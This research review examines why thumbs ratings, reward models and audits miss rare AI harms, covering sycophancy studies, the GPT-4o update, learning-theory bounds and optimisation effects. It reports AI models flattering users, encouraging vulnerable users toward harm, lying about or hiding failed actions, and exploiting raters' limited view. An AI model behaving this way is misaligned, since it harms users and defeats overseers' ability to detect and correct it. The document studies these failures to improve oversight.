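The best evidence from real use is in *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgements are not really their own, or actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy,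 passed moral judgement on their partners, or repeatedly wrote messages for them to send to a love interest.

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic gives the severe rates for value judgements and actions as roughly 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

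To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers graded a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. An overseer searching the thumbs-downs would therefore have found them less often than in a random sample of rated conversations.

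The pattern reversed in some cases where users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote. Approval was well below average where users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and where they seemed to have adopted value judgements that were not their own. But users who had come to hold false beliefs, and in some cases had ended relationships or confronted people because of those beliefs, still gave above-average ratings. Most of these users expressed no regret.

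The low ratings in the first two groups are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, so it partly selected users who were already unhappy. It would have missed people who regretted a message but never returned to tell Claude. The researchers also could not check the classifier against a confirmed example of a user acting on a distorted value judgement, because they found none.

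The main comparison is also limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The classifier may also have flagged long, warm, personal conversations that users liked for other reasons. To validate it, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 exactly matched 74% of those 350 labels and came within one grade on 96%. That is far too few labels to show that false alarms are rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the severe rates are rough. False alarms are a smaller problem for the comparison of ratings. If the wrongly flagged conversations were ordinary, they would have pulled the flagged group's approval towards the average and made the gap look smaller than it is.

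The researchers then tested whether a *preference model* (also called a reward model) would discourage such replies. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and kept the 360 that did so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the best of a growing number of these replies, which imitates training against it with growing force. It was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but its choices barely changed the share of disempowering ones. It did not reward them as strongly as raw thumbs ratings might, but it did not reliably penalise them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

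### Experiments with flattering models

Observational data cannot show how the same person would have rated a different reply, but experiments can compare similar groups. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users excessively. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

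After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Across this and two other experiments, with 2,405 people in total, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. There was no neutral version, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of being told off.

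In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to be objective, one to be mildly flattering and one to be strongly flattering, and gave the fourth, ordinary version no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Naveed and Fain then had about 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others use one for feedback on emails.

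Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the flattering ones. The study therefore illustrates both problems in the invented table, since more accurate behaviour got lower ratings and very different behaviour got similar ratings. But with only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also did not find that flattery harmed the participants, since neither the quality of their emails nor how often they changed their opinions differed significantly.

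People still prefer sycophantic models when they can compare models directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their chosen model had given the most useful advice.

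### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Overseers can also miss common harms this way. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update changed the model's default personality, so users could encounter the flattery in any ordinary conversation. A sample of a few hundred conversations would have contained many examples, but OpenAI had not designed its tests to count them.

OpenAI reports that its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good before the launch, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users.

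OpenAI then had to weigh the unease of some expert testers against the favourable A/B tests, and it trusted the tests. Some of the testers had been more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none had explicitly reported sycophancy. The company later called the launch the wrong decision.

The same kind of feedback had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the added thumbs signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. An A/B test that uses thumbs ratings is a poor check on a model trained with them, because any flaw that users like will raise both the training reward and the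 test score.

The rollout finished on a Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and later withdrew the update. OpenAI does not report whether the thumbs-up share ever fell.

Afterwards OpenAI decided that behaviour problems such as deception and unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, planned an optional early test phase for some releases, and promised to give more weight to experts' spot checks. These changes address the failure directly because they no longer allow good ratings to outweigh other evidence. However, the new evaluations test for sycophancy, and the next fault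 that users like may be a different one.

### Training that targets the users who approve

Training on ratings can produce harmful behaviour that is rare and that raters approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulations with small models that are now old. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

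In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the 2% were gullible, but the result also held with descriptions that did not imply this.

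This behaviour raises the average rating, because the model pleases the 2% without annoying anyone else. Training on ratings tends to remove the harms that users mark down and to preserve or strengthen those they reward. The harms that remain after such training are therefore likely to be harder to find in ratings than the original ones.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training data. This improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had a judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a setting where a booking tool had failed, the model stopped lying that the booking had succeeded and learned to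 talk users out of booking instead.

These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The results show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users who reward harm, but not how many such users exist or whether a current developer's training would have the same effect.

### Harm that appears after the rating

Users usually rate a reply within seconds or minutes, but its effects may take weeks to appear. Someone who asks whether to confront a relative may like a confident answer, give it a thumbs-up, and regret following it a month later. The rating reflects the user's sincere opinion of the conversation, but it does not measure the outcome of the advice.

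If users never change their ratings, the harmful conversation remains in the data as a success. More ratings of the same kind do not help, because users give them too early to reflect the harm. A user's later regret may count, as in some of the Claude cases, but only if the user returns to the same conversation to express it.

### Harm that the rater cannot observe

A user who asks an AI agent to book a flight sees the agent's message but usually not any failed requests behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train a model on the judgements of people who see only part of what it did.

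In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of messages. A failed installation normally leaves an error in the log. But if the agent switches off error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. A rater who doesn't suspect this prefers the empty log to one with an error, so the agent learns in training to hide its failures.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then judge the expected value under that belief. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained agent looks better to the rater than an agent behaving in the truly best way would, and the rater overestimates its work more. In *overjustification*, the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated, for example by producing long logs that the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks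 best to the rater isn't the best behaviour, training on the rater's judgements leads to at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

Knowing the rater's beliefs exactly would not always help. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, and the rater considers both equally likely. If the rater would value an installation with messages on at 8 points and one with messages off at 2, comparisons with other logs depend only on the average, 5. Values of 5 and 5, or of 2 and 8, would lead to the same choices, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show that the rater objects to switching off error messages.

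According to Lang and colleagues, the differences in value that remain hidden are those that cancel out in the rater's expectation for every possible observation and could arise from some way of valuing the individual states the agent passes through. If no such difference exists, the comparisons determine the rater's values up to a constant, and small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four small simulated tests, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour three times, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case had left the values ambiguous.

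### Raters who select themselves

A harm that many users recognise may still be missing from the ratings if those users do not rate. People who stop using a chatbot after bad advice leave no further ratings, while those who still trust it can leave many, so the average increasingly reflects the satisfied users.

Selection can also create false trends. Suppose that 10,000 rated conversations include 100 disempowering ones and 2,000 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 9,000 and the disempowering share rises from 1% to 1.1%, even though there are still 100 disempowering conversations. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during 2025, and gives this effect as one possible reason. The study could not separate it from changes in the users, in what they were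 willing to discuss, or in the model.

Public complaints come from self-selected users too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them, while some other users welcomed the behaviour. Such complaints can alert an overseer to a problem, but their share of discussions does not show how often it occurs. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, and users cannot complain about behaviour they do not notice.

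### Asking about the harm directly

An overseer could replace the general rating with a specific question, such as whether the advice was objective. The answers can show how common the harmful behaviour is only if users answer differently after harmful conversations. The preprint of the Stanford study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), suggests they may not. People described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

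The question may work better when users have something to compare. In the experiment with three models, people who chose the challenging model were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say their choice gave the most objective advice. However, most participants did not choose the challenging model, and ordinary users see only one reply.

Asking users what they did is more promising than asking them how good the advice was. In some experiments, Cheng and colleagues had participants write a letter to the other person in an imagined conflict. After critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. Detecting a difference this large between two versions would take only about 55 letters for each, while the flattering version would get higher quality ratings at any sample size.

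Even with a good question, a rare harm is hard to detect. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations contained such flattery, the share of letters with an apology would fall from 75% to 74.975%. The overseer would need about 18.5 million letters to detect this fall, even if they knew the normal share exactly.

### Following up later

Asking users again after some weeks can reveal harm that appears late. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The follow-up has to reach users who have stopped using the product, or it will miss many of those with the most reason to complain.

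Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of harmed users report regret a month later, along with 1% of everyone else. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the share reporting regret rises from 1% to 1.029%, and detecting that rise takes about 730,000 responses. If the overseer can trace each response to its conversation, about 10,000 responses are enough. About 103 of them will report regret, and experts who read those conversations have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case.

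Following up with users reveals little about harm to those who still believe something false. Most of the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs showed no regret, and some would presumably say a month later that the advice was excellent. In these cases, the overseer needs someone other than the user to judge the conversation.

### Expert review

Experts can recognise harm that users like, but the number of conversations they must read to find it depends on how the overseer selects them. Reading the worst-rated conversations is efficient when users mark harm down. In the invented example where harmful conversations get a thumbs-up 85% of the time and harmless ones 75%, it is less efficient than random sampling. Experts would have to read about 5,000 thumbs-down conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 2,995 random conversations.

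Checking a random sample of conversations, or using a judge that looks for the specific harm, avoids this problem because neither method depends on the user's approval. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, AI judges recognised open encouragement of harmful behaviour well but often missed subtle steering. Benchmarks that used other prompts had missed even open encouragement, so the overseer should check conversations from the model's actual use or training.

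Experts who read only the transcript lack some of the same information as the user. They cannot tell a false claim that a booking succeeded from a true one unless they can also see the booking system's records. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information, and finding ways to question the model about what the rater cannot see. A database entry provides full information about a failed booking, but there is no comparable record of damage to a friendship, so experts can judge only whether the advice was likely to cause it.

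## What a reward model can learn about rare cases

An overseer who has found a harmful behaviour usually wants to train it out of the model. For that, the reward model has to learn a rule that separates harmful responses from harmless ones, including responses nobody has labelled. Learning theorists know fairly precisely how many labelled examples this takes, but their guarantees mostly concern average error, which mistakes on a rare harm hardly affect.

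### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives randomly drawn, labelled examples and chooses a rule for labelling new ones. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives the usual definition of success: with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule mislabels at most a share ε of new examples from the same source. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to ε. The guarantee must hold no matter how the examples are distributed or which rule in a fixed set of candidates, called the *class*, is correct.

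A more flexible class of rules requires more examples. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each conversation has a suspicion score, and each rule flags every score above some threshold. These rules can label any one conversation either way. With two conversations, no threshold flags the lower score without also flagging the higher one, so d = 1. Rules that flag all scores between two limits can label two conversations in all four ways, but they cannot flag the lowest and highest of three without also flagging the middle one, so d = 2.

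If some rule in the class is always right and the labels contain no errors, the number of examples needed is a constant multiple of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Hanneke proved that a learner can achieve this by training many rules on overlapping parts of the data and combining their outputs by vote. Earlier lower bounds show that, for small ε and δ, every learner needs at least (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ) examples and at least (d − 1)/(32ε). With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first bound is about 4,600, and the second is about 31,000 for a class with d = 1,000. At δ = 0.05, the first bound is 2,993, almost the same as the rule of three gives. The reason is also the same, because a learner that has seen no examples from a region cannot know how to label it.

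### Noisy labels and imperfect rules

Under *bounded noise*, each label has a probability of at most η, which is below one half, of being wrong, and the best rule still belongs to the class. According to *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026), the number of examples needed then grows as d/(ε(1 − 2η)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the extra error compared with the best rule. If one label in ten is wrong, the learner needs only 25% more examples.

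The number of labelled examples needed rises as the labels become closer to random, which may happen often when raters compare two similar answers. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) shows that this number keeps growing until it reaches about d/ε². Beyond that point, knowing a limit on the noise no longer helps.

Often no rule in the class is right everywhere, whatever the quality of the labels. In this *agnostic* setting the worst case is again about d/ε² examples, but a class that contains a nearly perfect rule needs fewer. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how many fewer. If the best rule has error L, their learner's extra error after n examples is at most a constant times

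√(L(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

and no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The constant in their proof is 200 million, so the formula shows how the requirement scales rather than how many examples to collect.

The table compares these settings for ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Situation | Examples grow as | Examples per unit of d |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect rule in the class, correct labels | d/ε | 1,000 |
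| Best possible rule in the class, labels wrong up to 10% of the time | d/(ε(1 − 2η)) | 1,250 |
| Best possible rule in the class, labels wrong up to 40% of the time | d/(ε(1 − 2η)) | 5,000 |
| Best rule in the class wrong on 1% of cases | Ld/ε² | 10,000 |
| Best rule in the class wrong on 30% of cases | Ld/ε² | 300,000 |

These guarantees cover even the least favourable distribution. Neural networks can have enormous VC dimensions and still often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require. But an overseer who relies on this has evidence about typical cases, which don't include rare harms.

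### Average error and rare slices

None of these guarantees covers a slice of cases rarer than ε. If the harm arises in 1 in 1,000 prompts and the reward model prefers the wrong response in all of them, its accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points lower than if it got them all right. A learner with ε = 0.001 can therefore meet its guarantee and still be wrong about every harmful case. To ensure an error of at most 10% within the slice, the overseer must set ε to 0.0001, which requires ten times as many examples when there is no noise and up to a hundred times as many in the agnostic setting.

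Accuracy tests won't reveal the problem either. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons, and it predicted raters' choices 72.6% of the time. At that accuracy, a test would need about 1.2 million comparisons to detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points with 80% power, even if the overseer knew the normal accuracy exactly.

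The overseer could instead demand a guarantee for each slice separately. Hanashiro and colleagues study a learner that can draw examples from k sources, such as different groups of users, and must do well on all of them. Without noise, this takes about (d + k)/ε examples. Extra sources cost little because one rule is right for all of them. With bounded noise, the requirement rises to about

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

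The learner can still learn the shared rule from pooled data, but it has to check that the rule works on each source, and this check takes more labels when the labels are noisy. For instance, if even the best rule disagrees with 25% of a source's labels, it takes about 480 labels from that source to distinguish the best rule from one that disagrees with 30%.

The theory also assumes that the learner can draw examples from any source at will. An overseer who can only sample ordinary traffic would need about 480,000 conversations to collect those 480 labels from a slice that makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations.

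### The construction behind the lower bounds

The standard proof that learning takes about d/ε examples uses a situation much like the running example. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a version in which one case has probability 1 − 4ε and is uninformative because every rule in the class labels it the same way. The remaining 4ε is spread evenly over d rare cases, which the rules can label in any combination. Seeing the label of one rare case therefore gives no information about the labels of the others.

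Let the rare cases have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so that ε = 0.00025, and suppose that there are 100 of them. A learner that guesses on every case it has not seen will be wrong on half of those. To bring its average error down to ε, it must have seen half of the rare cases, which takes about

100 × ln 2/0.001 ≈ 69,000

examples. Only about 69 of these are rare cases, and the other 69,000 or so teach the learner nothing. Without any examples at all, its accuracy would already be 99.95%.

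Real harms are usually more alike than the ones in this construction. Someone who has seen ten dangerous dosage errors can probably recognise an eleventh. But the construction shows that any such generalisation must come from similarities between rare cases, not from the large amount of ordinary data.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which every case has a definite correct label, although no rule in the class gets every label right. They spread a small probability over very many rare cases and label each by flipping a slightly biased coin. The best rule calls these cases all harmful or all harmless, depending on the direction of the bias. A learner can memorise the cases it has seen, but most of the error comes from unseen cases, for which it must work out the bias from a small sample.

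The difficulty depends on K, the largest number of cases on which two rules in the class can disagree. When K is finite, Ben-David and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows with K^(1/3)/ε, so making K a thousand times larger requires about ten times as many examples. When K is infinite, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², even if the labels are perfectly consistent.

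### Feedback that is informative in few contexts

The same difficulty arises with feedback from raters. In Gaikwad's setting, described earlier, raters favour one of two answers only in a rare set of contexts with prevalence α. In those contexts, they choose that answer with probability ½ + β.

Gaikwad considers two possible worlds, as in Le Cam's method, in which the raters lean in opposite directions. The *separation*, γ, is the value lost, averaged over all contexts, by acting as if one were in the wrong world. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the slice makes up 1 in 1,000 contexts, γ is therefore at most 0.001.

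A comparison outside the slice gives no information about which world is real. A comparison inside it gives, on average,

κ = 4β artanh(2β)

units of information, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two possible distributions of answers. After n contexts, the learner has at most nακ units in total. A general inequality says that the chance of choosing the wrong world is then at least ¼ exp(−nακ), so the expected loss of value is at least

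(γ/4) exp(−nακ).

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, raters inside the slice split 60 to 40 and κ is about 0.081. To cut the loss to a fortieth of the separation, the exponential has to fall to one tenth. That takes at least about 28,000 comparisons, about 28 of which come from the slice.

Gaikwad then adds a detector that recognises the slice perfectly. The learner asks for labels only when the detector flags a context, and follows the majority of those labels. With T labels, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tβ²), so (ln 40)/0.02 ≈ 184 labels are enough. On average, the learner has to screen 184,000 contexts to get them.

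The figure of 28,000 counts contexts, while 184 counts labels, so the two are not directly comparable. In the proof of the lower bound, the learner sees n contexts and decides for each one whether to ask for a label. It may know in advance which contexts belong to the slice, so the bound of 28,000 contexts applies with or without a detector. A detector reduces the number of labels needed, because nobody has to label contexts outside the slice, but it does not make the slice appear more often. A normal approximation suggests that the real requirement lies between the two bounds, at about 96 labels from 96,000 contexts.

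Even the saving in labels depends on a very accurate detector. Suppose the detector catches the whole slice but also flags 1% of all other contexts. Then only one in eleven flagged contexts belongs to the slice, and the raters' lean among flagged contexts shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.9. By the same formula, a learner that follows the majority would need about 22,000 labels and two million contexts. An expert who removes the false alarms would bring the number of comparisons back to 184.

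The theorem also assumes that the raters' lean reveals the right answer. If they leaned the same way in both worlds, no number of comparisons would distinguish the two. Gaikwad describes simulations to test the predictions, with slices of 1%, 5% and 10% of contexts, but reports no results.

### Comparisons pooled over different people

Raters may also disagree because the same response is good for some people and bad for others. Suppose option A gives 95% of people a benefit of 1 unit and the other 5% a loss of 100 units, while option B affects no one. On average, A is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 units, so B is much better. But if everyone chooses according to their own interest, A wins 95% of the comparisons.

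Developers usually fit reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each response a score u and assumes that raters prefer a to b with probability

exp(u(a))/(exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

If A wins 95% of comparisons, its score is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 higher than B's. Training on this reward model would favour A, the harmful option. The difference in scores would be the same whether the losers lost 10 units or 10,000, although A is worse on average once the loss exceeds 19. If the harm fell on 1 person in 1,000, A would win 99.9% of comparisons and score 6.9 higher than B.

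Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with hidden context, a reward model trained on raters' comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

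The Borda count, a well-known voting rule, can favour a different option from majority rule when there are more than two options. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. If the developer removed C from the data, A would come out ahead. The reward model's ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were in the comparison set.

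Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of fitting a reward model to comparisons can always recover even the correct order of average values, however many comparisons there are. The example shows why, since losses of 10 and 100 units lead to exactly the same choices but different rankings by average value. The reward model still ranks responses correctly when people disagree, provided that their deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and that distribution is reasonably well behaved. A response that is slightly good for most people and disastrous for a few does not meet this condition.

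Numerical ratings can in principle do better, because fitting them by least squares recovers the average rating. But the scale must go low enough to reflect how bad the harm is. If 95% of raters give A five stars, the other 5% give it one star, and everyone gives B four, A still has the higher average, 4.8 to 4.0.

### Optimisation makes rare errors common

Developers use reward models to select responses or to train other models, and both uses can make a rare error frequent. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, and the reward model scores the harmful ones above all others but ranks the rest perfectly. It would still rank at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-N would select a harmful response whenever the N candidates included one.

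| Candidates (N) | Chance of selecting a harmful response | Quality of the best of N with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 |

The last column gives quality in standard deviations above the average response, assuming quality follows a bell curve. In that case, the best achievable quality grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N), as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes. Raising N from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles the possible gain but makes a harmful choice 63 times as likely.

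Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty, known as *KL regularisation*, for moving away from the original model. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result of this training, in which each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(λ × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. If the reward model scores all harmless responses equally and harmful ones higher by Δ, a harmful share of 0.1% rises to 2% at λΔ = 3, to 13% at λΔ = 5 and to 52% at λΔ = 7.

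Low error on the training data can therefore accompany high regret. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which all comparisons but one concern the same pair of actions. The standard method, which fits all the data as closely as possible, can choose a wrong action because of the single noisy comparison of another pair. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however often raters compare the first pair. A *pessimistic* method, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks towards zero.

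### Data coverage and the alignment dimension

Theorists describe this risk in terms of *coverage*, or how well the training data represent the responses that an optimised model might produce. Zhao and colleagues measure it with a coefficient D². They take any two reward functions the learner might consider and divide the largest squared difference between them on a single response by their average squared difference over the data. If D² is large, two functions can be almost identical on the data and still differ sharply on some response.

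Rare harms make D² large. If two reward functions differ by 10 points on 1 response in 1,000 and agree on all others, the largest squared difference is 100 and the average is 0.1, so D² is at least 1,000. In general, D² is at least 1/p, where p is the prevalence of the responses in dispute. The number of samples that Zhao and colleagues' learning method needs includes a term proportional to D², so that term grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They also show that KL regularisation can lower the requirement from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε when ε is small. But ε is the shortfall in the average objective, which gives rare responses little weight.

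*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds that the best reward achievable by selecting among a model's responses depends on how well the model covers good responses and on the reward model's mean squared error. Best-of-N can reach this limit if coverage is good for every response and the developer chooses N well, but it can fall short if coverage is good only on average.

These analyses of selection take the reward model's accuracy as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when labelled data alone is enough to learn both the reward function and how to choose good responses. In their setting, each response is either good or bad, and for almost every prompt the original model has a fixed minimum chance of writing a good one. If that chance is one half, 14 candidates will include a good response at least 99.9% of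 the time, but the learner still has to identify it.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the *alignment dimension* of the class of possible reward functions is finite. This dimension is defined using items that each consist of a prompt and two responses. The class *shatters* a set of items if, for every way of choosing one response from each item, it contains a function that accepts the chosen responses and rejects the others. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. It is much like the VC dimension, but for pairs of one good and one bad response. Their learner trains a rule for comparing two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

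The guarantee still concerns a random prompt, so a learner can meet it while choosing a bad response on a share ε of prompts, all of which could belong to the same rare slice. If the alignment dimension is finite, more data can eventually make ε smaller than the slice's share of prompts. But a developer who stops at ε = 0.001 may have learned nothing about a harm that arises in 1 in 1,000 prompts.

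### Targeted data

The most direct remedy is to add labelled examples from the slice to the training data. If the slice makes up 10% of the training set instead of 0.1%, a model that gets all of it wrong loses 10 points of accuracy, so it can no longer score well without learning the slice. An average error of 1% on this mixture guarantees an error of at most 10% within the slice. On ordinary data, the same guarantee would require an average error of 0.01%.

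But the developer must know where to look. Gaikwad suggests either training two preference models on different kinds of information and flagging contexts where they disagree, or training a detector on the contexts where a model's errors were largest in an audit. The first method misses errors that both models share, and the second needs an audit large enough to include the rare cases. The added data must also match the harm. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding general safety data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour towards the few users who rewarded it.

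### Conservative objectives

A developer who cannot find the rare cases can still make the model more cautious where the reward model may be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves, in a simplified setting, that a suitable form of pessimism does strictly better than best-of-N, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* finds that using the reward model's uncertainty can achieve the best possible regret. Both methods depend on a good estimate of that uncertainty. If the estimate is low for a rare harm that the reward model scores wrongly, they would not make the model more cautious.

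Disagreement between raters can also be a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible values for each response instead of a single score. They tested them on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model ranked the harmful answer above a safe one.

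A standard reward model did so 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers used the range's average, but the rate fell to 13.4% when they used the lowest 1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

In the example where 5% of people lose 100 units, this approach would choose correctly if the model had learned the range of values well, because the lowest 1% of values for option A are all losses. If only 1 person in 1,000 were harmed, the 1% cut-off would fall among the people who benefit, and the approach would choose A again. The developer would have to use a cut-off below 0.1%, and estimating that part of the range takes many more examples.

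A stronger KL penalty limits the damage even if the developer knows nothing about the slice, but it also limits what the model gains from training. Gaikwad shows that weaker optimisation slows the drift towards a slice that the reward model overrates but does not reverse it. To reverse it, the developer needs a penalty that is correlated with the slice, such as one based on a detector. Designing such a penalty again requires some idea of what the harm looks like.

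### Online feedback

Developers can also collect new labels on the partly trained model's responses. When training exploits an error in the reward model, the responses that reveal the error become more common and easier to find. If the harmful share has risen from 0.1% to 2%, about 150 correctly labelled responses give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful response, whereas the same chance would have required 2,995 before training. The developer can then correct the reward model and train again.

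Zhao and colleagues analyse a two-stage version that combines feedback on the original model's responses with feedback collected later. If the original model has good coverage, the total amount of feedback needed is the sum of the amount needed to cover rare responses and the amount needed to reach the desired accuracy. With existing methods, it is typically the product of the two. The model must still produce the harmful responses while the developer is collecting labels. A harm that depends on an unusual prompt stays as rare as the prompt, however much training has changed the model's answer to it.

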